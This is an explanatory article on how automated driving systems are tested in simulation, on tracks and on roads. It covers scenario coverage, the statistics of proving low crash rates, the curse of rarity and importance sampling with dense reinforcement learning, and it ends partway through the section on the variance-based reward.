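# Testing automated driving in changing traffic, and the problem of covering rare situations

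## What is being tested, and why a fixed list of tests is not enough

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, without relying on a human to take over. Robotaxis use such systems, and so do some shuttles and self-parking cars. Testing one means gathering evidence about how it behaves in traffic, especially in the rare moments when somebody could get hurt. Developers, regulators and academic researchers do this in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Testing is hard because other road users react to the vehicle, so the situations it will meet depend partly on what it does, and nobody can list them all in advance.

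*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, spells out what "all the driving" includes: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The regulation ties every system to an operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which its developer designed it, such as certain roads, areas, hours or weather. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, below 70 km/h, without snow. This narrows what needs testing, but the tests must still account for every other road user in that city.

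### One cut-in, step by step

A vehicle is driving itself along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). In the lane to its right, 20 metres ahead, a car doing 20 metres per second starts to move into the vehicle's lane. Engineers call this a cut-in.

The vehicle's cameras, radar and laser scanners detect the other car, and the software estimates its position and speed (sensing). The software then assesses whether the car is changing lanes or only drifting, and whether it will brake afterwards (prediction). It chooses to slow down, hold its speed or move left (planning), and converts that choice into brake pressure and a steering angle (control). The loop then repeats with new sensor data. In the simulated drives of the motion-planning paper *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), it runs ten times a second.

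A common measure of danger is the time to collision, which is the distance to the other car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At the start it is 20 metres divided by 5 metres per second, or four seconds. If the vehicle holds its speed for one second, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and the time to collision falls to three seconds. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the gap after that second is 16 metres, the closing speed is 3 metres per second, and the time to collision has risen to more than five seconds. If it moves left, the car ahead hardly matters any more, but a fast car coming up from behind in the left lane now does. So the software's choice leads to quite different problems after one second, even before the other drivers react. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the general point that a self-driving car controls its own speed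 and steering but not other vehicles, pedestrians or the weather, so it has to plan by anticipating how they will respond.

### Why replaying a recording fails

Developers have many recordings of human driving, and the cheapest test is to play one to the software and compare its plan with what the human driver did. This is called open-loop testing. The software's plan never takes effect, so the next input is always the next frame of the recording. In closed-loop testing, the plan moves the vehicle, and the next input depends on the vehicle's new position.

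Suppose the human driver in the recording responded to the cut-in by moving left, but the software under test brakes. An open-loop comparison may count the braking as an error even though it is safe. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this penalty on valid alternatives as one structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Another is that an open-loop test covers only situations that a human driver got into, not those the software would have got into by itself.

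A simulator could let the vehicle move freely and replay only the other cars. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, does this to keep the trajectories realistic, although this means the other cars do not react. In the recorded cut-in, the car behind the human driver had no reason to brake, because the human moved out of the way. If the simulated vehicle brakes instead, the replayed car continues along its recorded path and hits the vehicle from behind.

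*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It rebuilt recorded real scenes in simulation and ran four driving models in them, once with the other cars replaying the recording and once with cars that follow their recorded path but brake when something blocks it. Under replay, 39 to 47 percent of the runs ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the driving model's fault, and 98 percent of the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end crashes, few of them after hard braking. When the other cars could brake, the number of runs with such crashes fell from 195 to 9 out of 656.

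The effect on crashes that were the model's own fault is much less certain. These rose from 113 to 139, which the abstract of *AETHER* presents as replay under-counting them, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. Li, Zhao and colleagues also did not check their reactive cars against real drivers. Replay clearly adds false crashes, but the experiment does not settle whether it also hides real ones.

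Open-loop tests can still be useful. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores of driving models on both kinds of test. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human one had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score, which could easily be chance. A composite open-loop score that counts collisions, leaving the road and progress did far better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. One of the eight, SafeDrive, came first on all the safety components but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which the closed-loop benchmark penalizes. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from what the two benchmarks reward, but eight models are too few to say how large that part is.

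### How harmless errors add up

Once the loop is closed, the effect of an error also depends on how many occur in a row. In the cut-in, with ten pictures a second and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the gap shrinks by half a metre if the system fails to recognise the car in one picture, which nobody would notice. If it fails twenty times in a row, the gap shrinks by 10 metres, half its original length. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) makes this point about misclassified objects and adds that such a sequence is much less probable than any single error in it. A test that scores pictures one at a time will therefore produce plenty of harmless errors but hardly ever a dangerous run of them.

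Errors can also compound. A driving model trained to copy human drivers learns mostly from examples in which the car is near the middle of its lane. A slight steering error puts the car in a position that is less common in those examples, where the model's next decision is likely to be worse. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of how leading driving models handle turns, describes this as a known weakness of models trained this way. Wang and colleagues suggest a slower version, which they call the snowball effect. A model that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2 percent of its score on a four-second test, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait out the red one, and run out of time. They offer this as a possible explanation for the gap between the two kinds of test, but do not claim to have shown it.

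### From "a car cuts in" to a test that someone can run

A scenario is a stretch of road with its users and conditions, and the way these develop over a short time. "A car cuts in on a motorway" is a scenario, but nobody can run it as a test, because it leaves out every number. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) set out the levels of detail that much of the field now uses:

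- A functional scenario describes the situation in words.
- A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, e.g. a gap of 5 to 50 metres.
- A concrete scenario fixes every quantity at one value, such as a gap of 20 metres.

Only a concrete scenario can become a test, and only after someone specifies what the vehicle should do in it. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) points out that the logical level is useful because testers can sample concrete scenarios from it.

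A fixed list is not enough because there are too many concrete scenarios. Suppose the cut-in is described by six quantities: the speeds of the two cars, the gap, how quickly the other car moves sideways, how hard it brakes afterwards, and the grip of the road. With ten values for each, there are 10⁶, or a million, combinations. Adding a car behind, with its own speed, distance and reaction time, raises the total to a billion. At twenty seconds each, running these one after another in real time would take more than 600 years. Simulators run faster than real time and in parallel, so a billion runs may be feasible, but another car with three quantities multiplies the total by a thousand again, and the example still leaves out rain, bends and motorcycles. *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019) expresses the space of concrete scenarios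 as the product of all the ranges, *I*₁ × *I*₂ × … × *I*ₙ, which has infinitely many points when the ranges are continuous.

Most of these points would be redundant if a system that passed a hard test always passed the easier ones, so that coping with a gap of 15 metres meant coping with one of 25. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this property rationality. They pair it with determinacy, which holds if a system that completes a manoeuvre from one state also completes it from every state along the way. Most test methods assume both properties, but most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not satisfy them. For such systems, a pass at one point on the grid is weak evidence about neighbouring points.

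Regulators use short lists of tests as a minimum. DGITM (2025), the French government's transport directorate, describes European and UN work as combining about ten "essential" scenarios, which every system must face, with the aim of covering the widest possible range of foreseeable situations. The EU's rules for automated valet parking, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), show how quickly even a modest list grows. The vehicle never exceeds 30 km/h or leaves the parking area, but one test requires a small object in up to eight positions, including behind a curve on a ramp, and the approval authority may demand further scenarios. Developers can also tune a system to a fixed list. *LaWanle* leaves out some popular simulator benchmarks because their few scripted scenes let a driving model fit the simulator too closely.

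### Two meanings of "adaptive"

"Adaptive testing" has two unrelated meanings in this field. One is that the traffic responds to the vehicle during a run. For example, the follower in *AETHER* brakes when the vehicle ahead slows down.

Adaptive testing can also mean that the tester chooses later runs based on earlier results. Suppose the system handles the cut-in at a gap of 30 metres and crashes at 10. The tester tries 20 next, then 15 or 25 depending on the result. Five runs locate the boundary to within a metre, whereas a fixed grid with one-metre steps would need about twenty. This search assumes that the system handles every gap above the boundary. If the system passes at 20 metres but fails at 26, the tester will miss that failure, because all later runs use gaps below 20 metres. A test campaign can be adaptive in one sense without the other. It can replay recorded traffic and choose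 each run based on earlier results, or use traffic that reacts to the system and follow a fixed list of runs.

### What a test result can answer

People who ask whether a system is safe usually want to know how often it will crash. To estimate that, testers need situations in the same proportions as in real traffic, or they need to correct for the difference. On ordinary roads, the estimate would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, according to Liu and Feng. A developer who wants to fix the software needs to know in which situations it fails, so it makes sense to choose difficult ones deliberately. Coverage, or how much of the operational design domain has been tested at all, also matters.

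An answer to one of these questions is a poor answer to the others. If a tester picks 1,000 difficult cut-ins and the vehicle crashes in 50, the 5 percent is not the vehicle's crash rate on the road, since real drivers seldom cut in like that. The result also doesn't show whether the tester ever tried a cut-in at night. Some of the crashes may not be failures of the vehicle. If a car cuts in 3 metres ahead while the gap closes at 10 metres per second, avoiding it by braking alone would take a deceleration of nearly 17 metres per second squared, far more than ordinary tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that most methods built around critical scenarios do not account for such limits and so lead testers to reject systems for crashes that no system could have prevented.

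### Where the tests take place

Simulation gives the tester the most control. The tester can set the map, the weather and every road user, and can repeat a cut-in a thousand times with one number changed, without anyone getting hurt. But simulation replaces the real sensors, tyres and people with models. *RECAST* (2026), a paper on simulating other vehicles realistically, reports that the same driving model produced different closed-loop results when only the rendering of the surrounding cars changed. A crash in simulation may therefore be caused by the simulator rather than the driving system.

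On a test track, the vehicle, its sensors and the road surface are real, and the tester decides what the other cars and dummy pedestrians do. The range of tests is narrow, though, because a track has a limited number of road layouts and each run takes time and equipment to stage. On public roads, everything is real, but the tester controls little beyond the route and the time of day. A dangerous cut-in may not happen for months and can't be repeated exactly, and other road users share the risk.

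In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, including a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the required parts of that validation as virtual, track and real-world testing, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road.

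## The statistics of rare events: how much driving proof would take

The most direct way to measure how often an automated driving system crashes is to count its crashes on real roads. A fleet can gather enough data on minor crashes in a few months. Death rates are much harder to measure. In ordinary American driving, somebody dies about once every 92 million miles, so a system that matches or beats that rate will have hardly any deaths to count.

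### Three divided by the rate

Suppose an event has probability R of happening in any one mile. The chance of driving a mile without it is 1 − R, and the chance of driving n miles without it is (1 − R)ⁿ. For small R this is almost exactly e^(−Rn). It is the chance that a car whose true rate is R will look perfect by luck. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence keeps driving until that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

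e^(−Rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / R ≈ 3 / R

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation with the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The death rate has changed little since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 294 million miles.

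The 95 percent means that a car with a death rate of R or worse would have had at most a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Safe cars can also fail the test. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. This is why Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound.

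### Why showing an improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human one. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would average about 3 deaths and the fleet 2.4, a difference too small to detect. Over 11 billion miles, the averages would be 124 and 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, its square root, so a gap of 25 is unlikely to be luck.

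Kalra and Paddock's formula makes the same comparison. With H for the human rate and λ for the fleet's, it is:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets a 5 percent limit on the risk of announcing an improvement that doesn't exist. The 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts the requirement to 5 billion miles, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real 20 percent improvement to 50 percent. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements take far more miles to detect. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred-car fleet. Detecting a halved death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles.

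| Miles needed, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure such a rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20 percent improvement on it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

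The totals in the injury and crash columns are much lower than those in the column for deaths, and a large fleet can reach them. But a low rate of minor crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could be good at avoiding scraped bumpers but bad at recognising a pedestrian at night.

The human rate used in these figures is itself uncertain, for several reasons that Kalra and Paddock give. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, people fail to report many injuries and crashes, and human driving keeps getting safer (the death rate was 1.73 in 1994). The rate also depends on which vehicles it covers. Their 1.09 includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the average. Without motorcycles the human rate would be lower, and automated cars would have to drive further to show that they match it.

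### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/R rule assumes that events occur at a constant rate per mile, that miles don't affect one another, and that the software, places and conditions stay the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the same model in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but acknowledge that it may not really hold.

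Crashes may not be independent, and this can greatly increase the number of miles needed. A power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights, for example, affects every robotaxi there within the same hour. Suppose crashes came in batches of ten, at the same average rate of R per mile. The average distance between batches would be ten times as long as the distance between independent crashes, so it would take 30/R clean miles, not 3/R, to rule out that rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the chance that a run fails depend on whether the previous run failed. The assessor then has to state how confident they are that such dependence exists, and in which direction.

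Software releases are a bigger obstacle to proving safety by driving. Strictly speaking, each release makes the car a different system, so its test mileage starts again from zero. The hundred-car fleet covers about 22 million miles a year, so with monthly releases no version would be driven more than 2 million miles.

A company also has few driverless miles in a new city at first. Waymo's robotaxis drove about 70,000 miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023, according to company figures cited by IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute. If the San Francisco cars had no crashes over those miles, one could conclude from the 3/R rule only that their crash rate there was below about 4,300 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twenty times the reported human rate.

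A minor software update does not invalidate everything the developer knew about the car, but the 3/R rule has no way to account for that earlier knowledge.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian analysis can take it into account. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible death rates, called the prior, and updates it with the driving record. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only a limited statement about the prior, because nobody could justify a complete distribution. For example, the assessor might be 90 percent confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. They then calculate with the least favourable distribution that fits the statement. If nobody has died so far, that distribution assigns the other 10 percent to a car very slightly worse than human drivers, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect.

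The assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good car and wants to reach 95 percent confidence, or 19 to 1, so the driving record has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. If R is the human death rate per mile, n death-free miles multiply the odds by roughly e^(Rn). The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Starting from even odds takes about 273 million miles, so the two methods nearly agree in that case.

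The method saves miles by relying on the assessor's prior confidence. In the favourable case the driving only raises that confidence from 90 to 95 percent, and the developer has to justify the first 90 with other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation results, and proofs about the simpler safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the car and uses no machine learning. They would base the figure on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be as safe as intended. There is little such history for driverless cars, because by the 3/R rule it would take more than 27 billion death-free miles per system to confirm a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Starting with 90 percent confidence in such a low rate therefore looks very hard to defend at present. The assessor also can never claim a rate better than the one in the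 original statement, however far the car drives.

A single death greatly increases the mileage required. To support a stricter claim, that the rate is below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, with the same 90 percent prior, the method requires about 186 million miles if there are no deaths and 3.9 billion if there is one. In the least favourable distribution for the one-death case, the good car is almost perfect. A death would be next to impossible for such a car, so the one that occurred is strong evidence that the car being tested is the bad one.

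Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to a car that moves to a new city or gets a new software version. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough to claim that it is as safe as human drivers there, and now moves to city B.

- If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous in B than in A, the old miles count in full and B needs none of its own.
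- If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, B needs about 19 million death-free miles.
- At 80 percent, B needs about 170 million, more than A needed from scratch.

The last result, though it looks paradoxical, arises because the assessor had direct reason to believe the car was safe in A but can extend that belief to B only through the comparison with A. However well the car did in A, the 20 percent doubt about that comparison remains. The figures are the same if A and B are two versions of the software in one city, so a developer who can't show that an update is harmless gains little from the old version's miles.

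Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or discard it. Their example is a car with unchanged software that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios on record, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84 to 90 percent that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and further winter driving hardly helps. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that old evidence is worth much less than the same amount of new evidence, even when the change looks favourable.

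Another option is not to require full proof before deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on staged deployment, in which the operator keeps the risk small at first. Each period of safe driving then supports a more confident forecast for the next limited period. The public still bears some risk while the evidence accumulates, but less at any one time.

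### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes the car's safety hard to improve as well as hard to measure. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. By their definition, the events that matter are so improbable, and involve so many variables, that most available data contain very little information about them.

Liu and Feng's theorem concerns how neural networks learn. At each training step, a program takes a batch of examples and works out how a small change in the network's parameters would improve the result for each one. The average of these changes is the gradient, and the program adjusts the parameters in that direction. Liu and Feng compare two ways of averaging the same batch, one that uses every example and one that keeps only the safety-critical examples (crashes and near-crashes) and sets the rest to zero. If critical examples have probability 10⁻ʳ, the variance of the first average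 is at least 10ʳ times that of the second, or at least a million times for one-in-a-million events.

The result rests on two assumptions. Write Y for one example's contribution to a single parameter:

- Ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. Their individual contributions may be large, but they cancel out.
- The size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the example is critical, so critical examples account for a share 10⁻ʳ of the average of Y².

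In the proof, both averages have the same expected value, μ, by the first assumption. The full average has a variance per example of E[Y²] − μ². By the second assumption, the average that keeps only critical examples has a variance per example of 10⁻ʳ E[Y²] − μ², which is at most 10⁻ʳ times the full variance.

To illustrate the effect on learning, suppose every critical example pushes a parameter up by 1, each ordinary example pushes it up or down by 1 at random, and one example in 1,000 is critical. The signal is then an average push of 0.001. It takes about a million examples for the random noise in the average to become as small as the signal, but only about a thousand if the pushes from ordinary examples are set to zero.

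Liu and Feng conclude that the full variance grows exponentially with rarity, provided that the variance of the critical-only average does not shrink exponentially. That condition is stronger than it looks, and the made-up case does not meet it. There, the full variance stays close to 1 however rare the critical examples become, while the signal shrinks. Training gets harder either way, but the theorem establishes only the ratio between the two variances.

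Liu and Feng say the two assumptions need not hold exactly in practice. They expect the second to hold best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. It could fail badly later. If critical examples produced gradients ten times as large as those from ordinary examples, the factor in the made-up case would drop from 1,000 to about 11.

These problems grow as cars get safer. Each tenfold cut in the frequency of critical events raises r by one, which in the made-up case increases the number of examples needed a hundredfold. The amount of test driving needed, 3/R, also grows as R falls. An engineer could train only on critical examples, but would have to pick them out first, and they would have to include more than crashes. Liu and Feng point out in their earlier draft that training a network to avoid crashes also requires near misses that the car handled well, because the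 network has to learn from successes as well as failures. Testers can use a related method, importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards.

The draft also separates rarity from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which is the rapid growth in the number of combinations as variables are added, as with the cut-in that needed a billion runs. Either problem can occur without the other. The board game Go has far more positions than any computer could list, yet deep learning has mastered it, and every game produces a winner and a loser to learn from. A system described by one number would suffer from rarity if it failed only at one value in a million. Driving has both problems, and each interferes with the usual remedy for the other. Methods for estimating rare events become unreliable as variables are added, and the deep learning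 methods that cope with many variables need plenty of informative examples.

Engineers often call this problem the "long tail". Liu and Feng consider the term vague and argue that the essential feature is the rarity of the events, not the shape of their distribution. That seems right for training and for estimating a crash rate, because a single kind of crash that happens once in 100 million miles poses the same problem without a long tail. But the shape matters a great deal to a developer who wants to find hazards and fix them one by one.

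### Event types nobody has recorded yet

In two imaginary cities, a car meets a dangerous situation once every 100,000 miles on average. The first city has ten types of dangerous situation, each occurring once in a million miles. After 10 million miles, the developer has almost certainly met all ten and can fix them. The second city has 100,000 types, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After 10 million miles, the developer has again seen about 100 dangerous situations, but nearly every one was a different type. Fixing all of them removes about 0.1 percent of the danger.

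The safety engineer Phil Koopman thinks that real traffic is more like the second city. He warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that, if so, developers might never make a car acceptably safe by driving it and fixing each failure. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he adds that a new type need not contain anything exotic. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding up a portable one involve the same ingredients, but the car should stop and then go at the first and wait for the worker to turn the sign at the second. The world also keeps changing, so new types replace some of those that the developer has dealt with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than anyone can afford, even if the car handles all the known ones. Whether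 finding and fixing can succeed depends on how heavy the tail is, which none of these works measures.

The 3/R rule applies again to a scenario type of known frequency. To be 95 percent sure of recording a type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, a tester needs about 3,000 scenarios. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) extends this idea to a whole set of categories by adding an imaginary unseen category of a chosen frequency and calculating how large a dataset must be to contain every category at least that common. But many types rarer than that could still add up to a large risk.

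The Good–Turing estimate addresses that total. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next event will be of a type not yet seen:

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events recorded)

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 events and sorted them into types, and 40 of the types occur only once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is then 40 / 1,000, or 4 percent. This works because any of the 1,000 events could have come last, and the last event would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 40 of them. *STADS* (2018), which brought the estimate to automated software testing, also uses its inverse to forecast when the next new type should appear, which at 4 percent is after about 25 more events.

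Good–Turing needs no list of the possible types and no guess at how many there are. It assumes that the events are independent draws from the same traffic that the car will meet later, so a record from a dry city can't be used to estimate the chance of meeting a new type of event in a snowy one. The record must also list every encounter, including repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability* that a catalogue of software defects with one entry per defect won't work, because every defect in it would count as seen once. They also distinguish between inputs that a testing program generates and those of real users. Similarly, a developer who applies the estimate to simulated tests learns how likely the next test is to produce a new type of event, which may be quite different from the probability for the next event on the road.

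Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound because on average it is slightly too high. That name is misleading for a single record. In their own simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53 percent of the runs. The estimate also varies a lot when the record is small. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example with 15 observations, three of which were the only ones of their type, so the estimate is 20 percent. One such type more or fewer would have made it 27 or 13 percent. Their remedy is to pull the estimate towards 50 percent when there is too little data, but this reflects how little is known more than it improves the measurement.

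The choice of types has the largest effect on the estimate. If the fleet assigns every event to the same type, nothing is ever new and the estimate is zero. If it distinguishes events by the exact speed and colour of the other car, every event is unique and the estimate is 100 percent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. As the activities were split more finely, the share of probability in thinly covered types rose, and with the finest division about 95 percent of the probability lay in types with fewer than five recordings. Two developers with identical records could therefore report very different figures, and a figure of 4 percent means little unless the developer also publishes the list of types. The estimate also counts every new type equally, from an unfamiliar piece of litter to a situation in which the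 car would kill someone.

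## Simulation that estimates a crash rate by oversampling danger

Simulated driving, like driving on the road, produces too few crashes to easily estimate a crash rate. Importance sampling addresses this by making dangerous events more common in the simulation. The tester's program sets how much more common each event becomes, so the tester can correct the estimate for the change.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions, suggests a looser version of the idea, choosing test routes by how critical they are. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the benefit is hard to quantify and proposes importance sampling as a possible remedy.

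### The weighted estimate

Let x describe one simulated run, i.e. where every vehicle starts and what every background vehicle does at each moment. (A background vehicle is any simulated road user that the test environment controls, as opposed to the vehicle under test.) In a naturalistic driving environment, meaning simulated traffic that behaves with the frequencies found in recorded driving, the run has probability P(x). If P(A|x) is the chance of a crash in that run, the crash rate per run is:

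P(A) = Σ P(A|x) × P(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same run in some more dangerous traffic. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P(A) = Σ P(A|x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the dangerous traffic, with each crash weighted by the likelihood ratio W(x) = P(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the tester draws n runs from q, adds up the weights of the runs that crash, and divides by n.

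Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, and the vehicle crashes in one tight cut-in out of 100 and never crashes in any other cut-in. Its crash rate is 1 in 100,000 cut-ins, so 10,000 runs of natural traffic would most likely contain no crash. The tester instead makes half of the cut-ins tight, which gives each tight run a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 are tight and about 50 end in a crash. The weights of those crashes add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

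The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if q(x) is above zero for every run that can occur naturally and end in a crash. If the tester's traffic never includes motorcycles, no weighting will recover the motorcycle crashes. Any probability above zero meets the condition, however small, but meeting it does not limit how many runs the tester will need.

That depends on the choice of q. The ideal q would produce only runs that end in a crash, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single run would be enough to find it. Nobody can build that traffic without already knowing which runs end in a crash, so testers try to approximate it.

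### How the weights get out of hand

If the program picks new manoeuvres for the background vehicles every tenth of a second, a 20-second run has 200 steps. The weight of the run is the product of 200 ratios, one for each step, of the form P(u|s) / q(u|s), where s is the situation at that step and u is the set of manoeuvres that follow.

Suppose each ratio is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average weight is 1, as it must be, but the variance of the weight after n steps is 1.25ⁿ − 1. That is about 1 after three steps, 8 after ten, and more than 10¹⁹ after 200. A typical 200-step run then has a weight below one trillionth, and nearly all of the average comes from runs with a combined probability of less than one in a million. A tester who draws none of those runs will get an estimate that is far too low.

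Early work largely avoided the problem by keeping the scenes simple. In 2016, Ding Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to a single lane change in front of the vehicle, which can be described with a few numbers. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used an adaptive form of sampling, which uses the results of earlier runs to shift the sampling distribution q towards the conditions that led to danger.

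### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) extended the approach to whole trips of up to 25 km. The background vehicles behave naturally almost all the time. At those steps q equals P and the ratio is exactly 1, so only the few steps at which the program interferes add to the variance. In the example above, interfering at three steps instead of 200 would reduce the variance of the weight to about 1.

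Every tenth of a second, each background vehicle on the simulated highway has 33 options: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 metres per second squared. A model built from recorded driving gives each option its natural probability. The program scores the danger from each background vehicle with a criticality measure, which multiplies a manoeuvre's natural probability by its probability of causing a crash. A cut-in with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 and a 50 percent chance of causing a crash would score 0.0005. Emergency braking with a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 would score only 0.00001, even if it were certain to cause a crash.

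The program selects the most critical vehicle and the manoeuvre it might make against the vehicle under test. A neural network sets the probability ε that the selected vehicle makes this manoeuvre. Otherwise, the vehicle does something else, chosen from its other manoeuvres in their natural proportions. All the other vehicles behave as usual. Suppose the manoeuvre is a cut-in with a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network sets ε to 0.1. If the cut-in happens, the program multiplies the weight of the run by 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If it doesn't, the program multiplies the weight by 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11.

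The network learns when to interfere by reinforcement learning, which works through trial and error. Each training run earns a reward, and the training program adjusts the network to make high rewards more likely. The rarity of crashes is again a problem, because at most moments nothing the background vehicles do affects whether a crash follows. Data from those moments only add noise, as in Liu and Feng's theorem. Feng and colleagues delete these moments and join the remaining ones into a shorter chain, which is why the method is called "dense" reinforcement learning.

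One reported crash shows why joining the critical steps helps. A car cut in and forced the vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and collided with the vehicle. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between puts the second manoeuvre directly after the first, so the learning algorithm can more easily connect the crash to the cut-in that made it possible.

To test this part alone, the researchers trained networks to cause as many crashes as possible by controlling the eight nearest cars. The dense version discarded 80.5 percent of the runs entirely and 99.3 percent of all time steps. It learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network that used all the data made no progress.

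### A reward that comes from the variance

Causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal for estimating a crash rate. A program that did so might produce one spectacular kind of crash over and over and ignore the kinds that matter on the road. The right goal is the lowest variance. Let I be 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one weighted result is:

σ² = (average of I × W² over runs from q) − P(A)²

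The second term is the same for every q, so the network only has to make the first one small. The training runs may come from a different traffic, b, whose weights are V(x) = P(x)/b(x). Averaging I × W × V over those runs gives the same quantity, because the extra factor corrects for drawing from b. Feng and colleagues put a minus sign in front and use the result as the reward for each run:

r = −I × W × V

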